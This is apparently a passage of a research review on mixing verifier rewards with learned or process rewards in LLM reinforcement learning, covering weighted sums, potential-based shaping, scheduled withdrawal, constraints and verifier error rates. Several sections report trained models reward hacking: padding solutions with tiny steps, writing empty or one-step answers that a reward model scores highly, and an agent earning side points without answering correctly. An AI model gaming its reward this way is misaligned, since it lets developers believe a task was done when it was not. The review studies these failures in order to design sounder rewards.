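Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, examined the relationships between the two forms and gave counterexamples. Trouble arises easily when the objectives are curved. Suppose the aim is to maximize −x² first and x second. The first objective has a single best point, x = 0, so strict priority chooses x = 0. A sum with weight M on the first objective maximizes −Mx² + x. Its slope is −2Mx + 1, which is zero at

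$$x = \frac{1}{2M}$$

This is above zero for every finite M. The curve is flat at its top, so a small step away barely lowers the first objective while the second rises at a steady rate, and there is no gap g to outweigh.

Training a neural network resembles this case more than the linear one, because success rates change smoothly as the parameters change. The practical effect is small, though, because the loss on the first objective is only 1/(4M²), or 0.0025 at M = 10 and 0.000025 at M = 100.

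A weaker guarantee holds whatever the shape of the problem. Suppose a designer maximizes accuracy plus w times the average proxy score, and proxy scores lie between 0 and 1. The policy with the highest total can't be more than w below the highest attainable accuracy, because its proxy score can't make up for a larger loss. With a weight of 0.01, the loss is at most one percentage point. The weight acts as a slack on overall accuracy, so the allowed loss doesn't grow over a long answer, as it can when a tolerance applies to every decision. But the guarantee covers only the policy that maximizes the sum, and training may stop well short of that policy.

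Fixed weights also can't express every reasonable preference. Suppose three trained models have accuracies of 80%, 74% and 70% and mean proxy scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. A designer who wants at least 73% accuracy and then the highest proxy score would choose the 74% model. It can't have the highest weighted sum under any weights, because it lies below the straight line between the other two. Choosing randomly between those two for each prompt could match its accuracy and beat its proxy score, which is why the problem disappears in the linear program over frequencies. But developers usually release one model, and the 70% model falls below the 73% floor.

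### Priority levels that do nothing

The record of goal programming gives some support to using weights instead of strict priorities. Amador and Romero (1989) analysed 20 preemptive models from the published literature and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant, meaning that the goals in them played no part in determining the solution.

A priority level is redundant when the levels above it leave only one plan. If the workshop's first-priority goal were exactly 40 hours of labour, its profit goal would never affect the plan. In the curved example, likewise, strict priority for −x² makes the preference for a larger x irrelevant. A modeller can write a long list of priorities without noticing that the first two already determine the plan. Romero criticized such careless ranking as naive prioritization.

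Defenders of goal programming reply that much of the criticism comes from misunderstanding the theory, and that the valid complaints have remedies. This seems right for redundancy. A planner can solve the program one level at a time, see where no alternative solutions remain, and then loosen a target or merge two levels. The redundancy finding therefore counts more against careless use of priorities than against priorities themselves.

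The warning applies to training too. A proxy is a redundant priority level if it may only break ties between policies' measured accuracies, but it often matters when it ranks individual answers.

The need for a common scale also carries over. Planners can't add a shortfall in dollars to an overrun in hours without a conversion, so they often divide each deviation by its target or range. Learned reward models have arbitrary scales too, and their spread matters as much as their range. *CORA* (2026) points out that when rewards are added before GRPO normalizes them, the one that varies more within the group may dominate the update. If 8 of 16 answers pass, the standard deviation of the verifier's reward is 0.5, but if only one passes, it is 0.24. A learned reward with the same weight and spread in both groups has about twice the relative influence in the second. *CORA* therefore computes a separate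 advantage for each kind of reward before applying the weights.

The analogy fails in other ways. A planner knows the coefficients and can compute the optimum, while a developer has to estimate everything from samples and stops training before reaching it. A dollar of profit is also worth the same however hard the planner optimizes, but Gao and colleagues' curves show that a point of proxy reward doesn't keep its value as optimization continues, so a weight that was right at the start of training can be wrong later.

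### A plain sum that keeps correct answers on top

The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives an early example of a sum that respects the priority. The Qwen team combined a rule-based verifier's result $r_v$, which is 0 or 1, with a learned reward model's score $r_m$, which can be any number:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

The function σ maps the learned score to a value between 0 and 1. Correct answers then score between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes no difference to GRPO, which compares each answer with the group average, so the formula is a plain sum with equal weights. The proxy's weight can be as high as 1 because σ never quite reaches 0 or 1.

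For the four answers from the start, with squeezed scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.2 for A, 0.7 for B, −0.1 for C and −0.9 for D. This preserves the lexicographic order, but the proxy now determines most of the spacing. The GRPO advantages are about +0.39, +1.25, −0.13 and −1.51, compared with +1, +1, −1 and −1 for the verifier alone, so training now encourages the correct answer A much less and hardly discourages the wrong answer C.

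The choice of prompts also limited the proxy's influence. The team trained the reward model to rank correct answers above wrong ones, using 618,000 problems with six responses each. For reinforcement learning, it kept only the 66,000 prompts on which 2 to 5 of 8 trial responses were correct, and sampled 32 responses to each. At a success rate of 25%, all 32 would fail only about once in ten thousand groups, so the verifier could nearly always separate some of the answers.

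### Fixed sums with computed step rewards

More recently, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested different weights in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions much longer than the reference. Both rewards were computed checks, so the experiment tests dense rewards in a weighted sum, but not learned dense rewards.

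The reward was λ times the process reward plus (1 − λ) times the outcome reward. The middle columns below give the limits the formula allows, ignoring the length penalty.

| Process weight λ | Lowest reward for a correct answer | Highest reward for a wrong answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.0 | 0 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 61.10% |
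| 1 (process only) | 0 | 1.0 | 63.73% |

The only mixture that guaranteed priority for correct answers produced the lowest accuracy of the five trained models. The best final-answer accuracy came from a reward that ignored the final answer. This suggests that training on a good dense signal can help a weak model get more answers right even when the reward doesn't give correct answers priority, which weakens the case for strict priority.

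The evidence is thin, however. Palandye and colleagues ran each setting once and call the differences indicative. With 1,319 test questions, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 points before counting variation between runs, so the dip at λ = 0.1 could be partly chance. The ten-point gap between process-only and outcome-only training is less likely to be chance. But each group had only five attempts, which puts outcome-only training at a disadvantage, consistent with Pu and colleagues' argument for larger groups.

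Accuracy also didn't reflect the quality of the reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically well formed, against 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the mixture with λ = 0.9. The process-only model's solutions also differed most from the reference length, by about 6.5 steps on average. Adding a little outcome reward was associated with better-formed solutions and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

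Two other studies found that a modest process weight helps and that its exact size matters little, at least for small weights. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on the outcome alone made the model worse than its pretrained version at abductive tasks, which ask for the explanation behind some observations. Adding a reward for matching the reference reasoning, with a weight of 0.2, fixed this. That reward was gated by the outcome, so the total wasn't a plain sum. *ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning about images, varied the weights of two shaping terms one at a time from 0.05 to 0.20, and the average score stayed between 68.5 and 69.3.

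### Fixed sums that models exploited

A sum can also go badly wrong. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The main reward was F1, a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Verma added a reward for answers grounded in the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Simple rules, not a learned model, computed all five parts from the transcript.

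Around step 500, the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and 88% of answers counted as grounded, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong output. Doubling the permitted length only delayed the collapse to step 1,416. Verma concludes that the model had learned to earn points for good behaviour without doing the harder work of answering correctly.

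The 6.9-point fall in accuracy is less certain than it looks. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma couldn't reconcile them, and the gap between them is larger than the fall. The evidence for the collapse doesn't depend on such precise measurement.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, tested the sum of a verified reward and a learned one, each with a weight of 1. They followed the recipe of Cheng and colleagues, who had kept training stable by adding a verified reward on a tenth of the problems. One process reward model was trained on human step labels, and another was trained without labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step was right or wrong.

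With the PRM trained on human labels, the verified reward didn't prevent exploitation. All three trained models ended up writing empty or extremely short responses, which this PRM scored at about 0.65. In one run, the collapse came earlier with the verified reward than without it. The PRM trained without labels was much harder to exploit. Both maths-specialized models finished training on it without exploiting it, with or without the verified reward. A general 7-billion-parameter model, however, eventually learned to write one correct opening step and stop.

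The sums did well before training collapsed. On the smaller maths model, verifier-only training averaged 43.2% over three benchmarks. Adding the verified reward to the human-labelled PRM gave 46.5% at the last checkpoint before the collapse, and adding it to the unlabelled one gave 47.2%. So the learned rewards provided useful information that the verified reward lacked, and the quality of the PRM mattered more than the presence of the verifier. Gadetsky and colleagues didn't vary the weights, and they note that different weights or more verified data might have changed the outcome.

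Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, supply the most telling case, because their sum respected a priority order and still failed. Their PRM marked each step of a solution and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole. One of their rewards was 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct plus 0.6 times the verdict. A "yes" earned at least 0.6 and a "no" at most 0.4, so the verdict always came first. (The verdict was the PRM's own opinion and not a check against the true answer.)

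The model responded by splitting simple operations into tiny steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, spelling out basic additions. If two steps are wrong in both solutions, the share of correct steps rises from 17/19 to 37/39, so padding raises the reward even though the solution is no better. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four designs that Rahman and colleagues compared. Training on the verdict alone averaged 41.1% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on true answers.

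Another of their designs combined advantages instead of rewards, weighting the verdict 0.8 and the steps 0.2, and divided each step's reward by the number of steps. Without a separate penalty on the step count, models went to the opposite extreme and wrote each solution as a single step.

### Whether different weights would have helped

Verma argues that no choice of weights could have fixed the search agent's reward. As long as each part is rewarded independently, the agent can earn some mixture of the easy points without a correct answer, and changing the weights only moves the weakness. The experiments behind this argument changed the form of the reward or removed parts of it, but didn't compare different weights in the same sum.

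The claim is too strong for sums in general, as the Qwen formula shows for a pass-or-fail verifier. F1 is graded, so there is no fixed gap between better and worse answers, and any positive weight on another term lets a model give up a little overlap to score higher on that term. But the weights limit how much it gives up. If all the side terms together can change the reward by at most 0.05, the policy that maximizes the sum loses at most 0.05 of average F1.

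The argument is much stronger for answers that tie. Suppose two solutions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment both get a "yes", but one has 17 of 19 steps correct and the other has 37 of 39. Their rewards are about 0.958 and 0.979. If these two form a whole group, GRPO turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as it would if the first had failed and the second had passed. Cutting the step weight from 0.4 to 0.04 makes the difference ten times smaller, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. Strict priority doesn't prevent this either, because it also ranks the second, padded solution higher when the verdicts tie.

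Giving the verified reward more weight has no direct effect on problems that lack one. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, nine-tenths of the problems had no verified reward, so a heavier weight could have affected them only through what the model learned from the other tenth.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the side terms by F1 × σ(F1), which rises from zero for a completely wrong answer to 0.73 for a perfect one. A completely wrong answer then gets no reward for good behaviour, but correctness still doesn't take strict priority. If the side terms can add up to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.7 and perfect behaviour gets about 1.17, more than the 1.0 for a perfect answer with no side points. In Verma's comparison, training on F1 alone collapsed into pointless repeated searching at around step 600. Training on the plain sum didn't collapse, so it did better than the outcome reward alone despite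 being exploitable, but it did worse than the gated version.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adds process scores to outcome rewards, but centres the process scores of the wrong answers in each group so that they sum to zero. A well-reasoned wrong answer still earns more reward than a badly reasoned one, but wrong answers as a whole no longer gain reward for sounding plausible.

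## The case for the learned reward as temporary or neutral guidance

In the failed examples above that added the rewards together, the extra reward stayed in the objective throughout training, so models kept optimizing for it long after it had stopped helping them answer correctly. Many designers wanted it only to help models learn.

Designers have tried to keep the guiding reward from becoming part of the goal by making it cancel out over a whole attempt, by shrinking its weight to zero during training, or by adding a constraint that stops it from lowering the task reward.

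### A bonus that cancels out

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described training a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, with a bonus for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in a loop. It earned the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away, so it could keep earning the bonus indefinitely without reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of added rewards to the form of the bonus. Their remedy gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards only changes in it. Moving from s to s′ earns

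$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The potential can be any function of the state, such as the negative of the distance to the goal or a PRM's score for a partial solution. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

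Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and that the last term goes to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return then shifts by the same constant, so the best policies don't change. In tasks that end, the last term remains, so the potential has to be zero in every terminal state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states.

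If the cyclist's potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and there is no discounting, riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points, riding back loses 10, and a loop earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, a cyclist who stays exactly 10 metres away gets 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points at every step. Discounted and summed forever, those points come to 10, the same total a cyclist gets by riding straight to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that single moves around a loop can earn positive bonuses, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

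Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. The exceptions are rewards that only rescale the original reward and cases where the designer knows something more about the environment.

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how fast a learner finds them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner that has no bonuses but takes its initial Q-values from the potential. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess at how promising each state is. Enough experience will correct a bad guess, but a finite training run may not provide enough.

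### What is left of it in GRPO

In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. All answers to a prompt start from the same state, so with no discount and a zero terminal potential, they all receive the same total shaping bonus, −Φ(prompt), regardless of correctness or length. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels this bonus. Neutral shaping therefore has no effect on an algorithm that gives each answer a single advantage. It can help only when the algorithm assigns credit to separate steps.

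In the algebra problem from the beginning, suppose a PRM gives the bare prompt a potential of 0.5. Two attempts set up the equation correctly, which raises the potential to 0.8. One then simplifies correctly (0.95) and the other makes a mistake (0.1). Both write a final answer, where the potential is zero by rule.

| Step | Bonus, correct attempt | Reward from this step on | Bonus, failed attempt | Reward from this step on |
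|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Simplification | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.70 | −0.80 |
| Final answer | −0.95 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total bonus | −0.50 | | −0.50 | |

The "reward from this step on" includes the verified reward of 1 or 0 and always equals that reward minus the potential just before the step. The slip therefore gets the most blame, and the correct simplification gets less credit than the set-up because success already looked likely by then.

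A policy-gradient algorithm that uses these figures is using the potential as a baseline. The potential before a step doesn't depend on which step the model takes, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, however bad the PRM is. A good PRM makes the updates less noisy, though a bad one can make them noisier.

Neutral bonuses are safe, but they can't help a model learn from problems it never solves. The verifier's average update on those problems is zero, and adding neutral bonuses keeps it at zero.

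Developers can also easily lose this neutrality by accident. If they reward changes in the PRM's score but forget to reset the score at the end, each answer's total bonus is its final PRM score minus a constant. The training reward is then an ordinary weighted sum of the outcome reward and the PRM score, and has all the problems of one.

Experiments in robotics suggest that neutral guidance often helps little. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, compared methods on 29 simulated tasks, each with a task reward and a hand-written heuristic reward. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone, while the heuristic reward alone generally beat both. But they used the heuristic reward itself as the potential, which it wasn't designed to be. The choice of potential affects how fast a policy learns, so a better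 one might have helped.

### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, drew on potential functions to design step rewards for maths. They reward a step by how much it changes the chance that some model, the "prover", will go on to reach the correct answer. If $Q^\mu$ is the chance that prover μ succeeds after a given step, then the progress made by step h is

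$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h,a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

The progress reward is a difference in potentials, where the potential is the prover's chance of success. Once an answer is complete, the prover has nothing left to write, so its chance of success is the verified result, 1 or 0. Summed over a whole answer, exact progress rewards therefore equal the verified reward minus a constant for the prompt. Adding them to the verified reward makes correct answers worth more and otherwise changes nothing, so the potential's nonzero final value is harmless.

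The training algorithm uses them differently, however. It credits each step with

$$Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the model's own chance of success after the step and α is a weight. The second term includes only that step's progress and leaves out the later gains and losses that would have cancelled it, so the theorem no longer applies.

This can change the best policy. Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods. With enough training, the model would always succeed by the first and would succeed 80% of the time by the second, while the prover succeeds 30% of the time by the first and 90% by the second. Any α above 1/3 then favours the second method, so the model answers correctly less often. Setlur and colleagues' theory accounts for such conflicts, since the guaranteed improvement shrinks when the prover and the model rank steps very differently. In practice,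 a trained model also has to estimate the progress, which adds further errors.

So progress rewards, as used, have the right form but don't meet the condition, and this departure also makes them useful. If the prover is the model itself, the update reduces to outcome-only training, apart from its scale. A different prover can show differences between steps that the model's own results don't. For example, a prover that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. With K = 4, a step that raises p from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance by about 0.16, three times as much. A step that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the prover's chance by less than 0.04, because it would probably have succeeded anyway.

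If a prover can succeed from anywhere, its chance of success doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. With strong provers, models learned to rephrase the question repeatedly without solving it. Each rephrasing left the prover's chance of success high and so earned another high reward, much as the cyclist's loop did.

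With progress rewards, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters were more than 7% more accurate after training than with outcome rewards alone, and they needed about a sixth as many samples to match outcome-only training. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though the models in training soon overtook it. Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to exploration, because progress rewards can encourage good steps in a failed attempt. These results are evidence for dense guidance, but this guidance is not strictly neutral.

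### Withdrawing the proxy

A designer who wants to use an arbitrary score can let it affect the goal for a while and then remove it. Researchers on classical reinforcement learning came to this after a setback. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, one group devised a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one, and a later group showed that the conversion could alter the best policy after all. The later group's alternative, which *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes, shrinks the added reward until nothing remains by the end of training. (A schedule can also run the other way, as in DeepSeek-R1's late preference training, which brings a learned reward in near the end.)

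Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested withdrawal on a language model that edits film trailers. They built tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, with 716 tasks for training and 81 from six other films for validation. The model picks shots in Content Selection, orders them in Narrative Sequencing, trims them in Rough Cut, and adds sound and transitions in Fine Cut. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, works in turns and can call tools in each one to view images, inspect audio or edit files.

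A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward. It scored each turn +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that advanced the task, 0 for routine operations, and −1 for errors and similar faults. Zhao and colleagues averaged three such judgments and compared the result with other attempts' scores at the same turn number. Each turn's advantage was then

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

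With λ = 0.5, a turn's process score that is two standard deviations above average cancels an outcome that is one standard deviation below average, so the outcome has no guaranteed priority.

All runs lasted 50 updates, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per update. One run used only the outcome reward, and another kept λ at 0.5 throughout. In a third, λ was 0.5 up to update 20, then fell along a cubic curve to 0.0625 at update 25 and zero at update 30, and stayed there.

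| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed λ | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Decaying λ | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The model averaged 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of turns or text before finishing. It scored 0.482 on Content Selection, barely above the 0.478 a program would get by selecting every shot. A plausible reason is that, under the scoring rules, looking at more footage can earn +1 while routine file operations earn 0. A model that already has what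 it needs may therefore earn more by inspecting footage again than by writing out the result.

Zhao and colleagues started the decaying run from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs differ only after that point and the comparison between them is fairly clean. But they chose the decay window after seeing the fixed run's curves and tested no other window. They also trained each variant only once, so the four evaluations behind each score measure variation in the model's answers, not variation between training runs.

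The lead over outcome-only training calls for more caution. Weighted by the number of tasks, Fine Cut accounts for about 0.030 of the overall gain of 0.034, and it is the only task type whose outcome has no deterministic check. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, provides the entire Fine Cut score and 60% of the Rough Cut score. On the two task types with fully computed scores, decaying guidance gained 0.052 on one and lost 0.017 on the other. So most of the evidence that temporary guidance beats outcome-only training comes from replacing one learned score with another, and the process reward may partly have taught the trained model what such judges score highly.

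There is also a less suspicious explanation for the gain on Fine Cut. It was the longest task, averaging 87 turns before training, and its attempts mixed good and bad turns far more than attempts at the other tasks did. A single outcome score gives little information about which of those turns to repeat. The judge that supplied the process reward also produced the measurements of good and bad turns, so those measurements don't establish which explanation is right.

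### Constraints in place of a schedule

A constraint can adjust the proxy's influence in response to results, so that nobody has to choose the dates in advance. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, applied one to intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses that an agent generates for itself on reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses help in games where points are rare and distract the agent in games where points are easy to find. Writing $J_E$ for the task reward and $J_I$ for the bonus, their aim is

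$$\max_\pi\ J_E(\pi)+J_I(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi')$$

In theory, this gives the task strict priority, since all policies that satisfy the constraint have the same $J_E$ and only the bonus can distinguish them. But the maximum is unknown, so Chen and colleagues train a second policy on the task reward alone and use its current performance instead. The main policy's task reward has weight 1 + α and its bonus has weight 1. α rises when the main policy does worse than the task-only policy and falls when it does better. Skalse and colleagues' policy-gradient method for strict priority uses the same kind of multiplier.

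In tests on 61 Atari games, a fixed sum of the task reward and the exploration bonus had a 49% probability of beating task-only training, while the constrained method had a 65% probability. The constrained method also had a 59% probability of beating a version in which the bonus decayed on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, which phased the bonus out without a preset schedule, but in a few it fell. In *Carnival*, the score jumped near the end of training just as α dropped, which a schedule that only reduces the bonus couldn't have produced. Gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus.

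Lee and colleagues changed the reference policy. In robotics, a policy trained on the task reward alone is often so poor that matching it is a weak requirement, so they required the main policy to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained only on the heuristic reward. On their 29 tasks, this method beat heuristic-only training with a probability of 62%, which Chen and colleagues' method did not do. They also asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of these rewards had a sign error that rewarded the robot for moving away. On a scale where 1 is the score from the expert-written heuristic, the constrained method scored 0.94 across all twelve, training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44, and potential-based shaping scored zero.

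A constraint of this sort is weaker than strict priority because it only sets a floor under the task reward. The three earlier models had accuracies of 80%, 74% and 70% and proxy scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Under strict priority, the first model wins. If the floor is 73% and the goal above it is to maximize accuracy plus proxy score, the third model is excluded and the second beats the first by 1.19 to 1.00. By setting that floor, the designer has agreed to accept a loss of up to seven points of accuracy for a higher proxy score, and in this case the loss is six.

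That model may be hard to find in training, though, because the algorithm always maximizes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum ranks the 74% model first. With these numbers, the 70% model has the highest total until α reaches 5, and the 80% model has it from then on, so training could alternate between those two as the multiplier changes. Lee and colleagues' method isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy either, and it keeps two policies in memory, which they expect to hinder its use with large language models.

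Constraints can also cap the proxy. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for each reward's "proxy point", the proxy value at which the ground-truth score peaks in curves like those of Gao and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, with an average of other text metrics as the ground truth. The two rewards were correlated, and their best joint values differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, so capping each at its own peak would have set the wrong limits.

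One version of their method keeps the model as close as possible to its original form while holding each reward exactly at its proxy point. If a reward overshoots, its multiplier can turn negative and push it back down. A version with only a minimum for each reward stops encouraging a reward once it reaches the target, but the reward may still drift past that point as training improves the others. Setting minimums is common. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also uses one main objective and a required level for each of the rest. A minimum suits a verified outcome much better than a proxy, because accuracy above the target is not a problem.

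Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved their evaluation scores. Their experiment had no verified outcome and used an average of automatic metrics as ground truth, so it is better evidence for capping a proxy in general than for any particular way of ranking the proxy below a verifier.

### When to stop, and what stays behind

To set a cap or a withdrawal date well, the designer needs to know when the proxy stops helping. Zhao and colleagues learned this from a run that had already gone wrong. Moskovitz and colleagues first found their proxy points by fitting a surface to several runs, then developed a search that adjusts the targets within a single run. Both methods need repeated queries to the ground truth. When *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model, it located the threshold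 by deliberately over-optimizing that model and comparing the results with a gold model.

Developers with a trustworthy verifier are in a better position, because they can track accuracy throughout training with little extra work. They could cut the proxy's weight as soon as accuracy falls while the proxy score rises. But accuracy may not fall until late. In the video-editing experiment, the outcome reward fell only after update 30, and by then the successful run had already finished withdrawing the proxy.

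Setting the learned reward's weight to zero restores the original goal but leaves the model's habits as they are. Outcome-only training then removes a habit only if attempts that show less of it do better. In the video-editing run, after twenty updates without any process reward, the model still made about 100 tool calls per attempt, nearly twice as many as the model that never had that reward. It ran out of budget in 6.2% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for that model, and its reasoning was even longer than the fixed-weight model's. The extra inspection may be why it did better on Fine Cut, which is what the guidance was for, but designers can't count on keeping only the good habits.

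Removing the learned reward after a collapse does nothing to help the model recover. Once a model gives only pleasantries or empty responses, as in Cheng and colleagues' and Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, every attempt fails, so GRPO has nothing to learn from and the model stays collapsed. The developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Zhao and colleagues in effect did when they restarted from update 20.

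## The case against giving the verifier absolute authority

Developers who cap or withdraw a learned score use the verifier to determine when that score has stopped helping. Critics of strict priority point out that the verifier is a proxy too. A passed check shows only that an answer matched a reference or that a program gave the expected output on the tested inputs, and developers want more than that. Strict priority also makes the verifier's mistakes final, because no learned score can raise a correct answer that failed the check above a wrong one that passed.

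How much this matters depends on how often verifiers err, and on whether the learned score is right when they do.

### How often checkers are wrong

A verifier can reject a correct result (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). It can also accept a correct result that the model reached in a way nobody wanted, such as by guessing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that this is also a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

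Tao and colleagues measured false negatives and false positives on 250 maths problems whose answers are hard to check, for example because of their complicated format. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers. The published rates imply that 386 were correct and 364 were wrong.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
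| Rule-based checker with more format conversions | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers were much more reliable when they accepted an answer than when they rejected one. At least 96% of the answers that each checker accepted were correct, but so were almost half of the answers that the strictest one rejected and a quarter of those that the best one rejected. The reward model with the low pass mark accepted nearly all the correct answers, but also nearly half of the wrong ones.

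Rule-based checkers do better on ordinary maths than on these problems, which were chosen for their difficulty. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested such checkers on four common training collections. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they wrongly rejected 14% of correct answers on average. These rejections became more frequent as the models got stronger, because only strong models solve the problems with complicated answers. On general science questions, one common checker rejected more than 40% of correct answers.

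Unit tests can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software repairs that developers long used to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of its tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole collection, had tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, while others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Both collections are for evaluation, but their tests came from open-source projects, where programmers wrote them to check a particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

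Even a formal proof checker, probably the most reliable verifier there is, establishes only that a proof is valid for its formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 issues in five formal benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove.

Code also provides the clearest evidence of results that pass in an unwanted way. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted. Some of the rejected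 changes were false positives that didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. A better test suite could catch the broken changes but probably not the badly written ones, where a learned score might help.

### What training does with the errors

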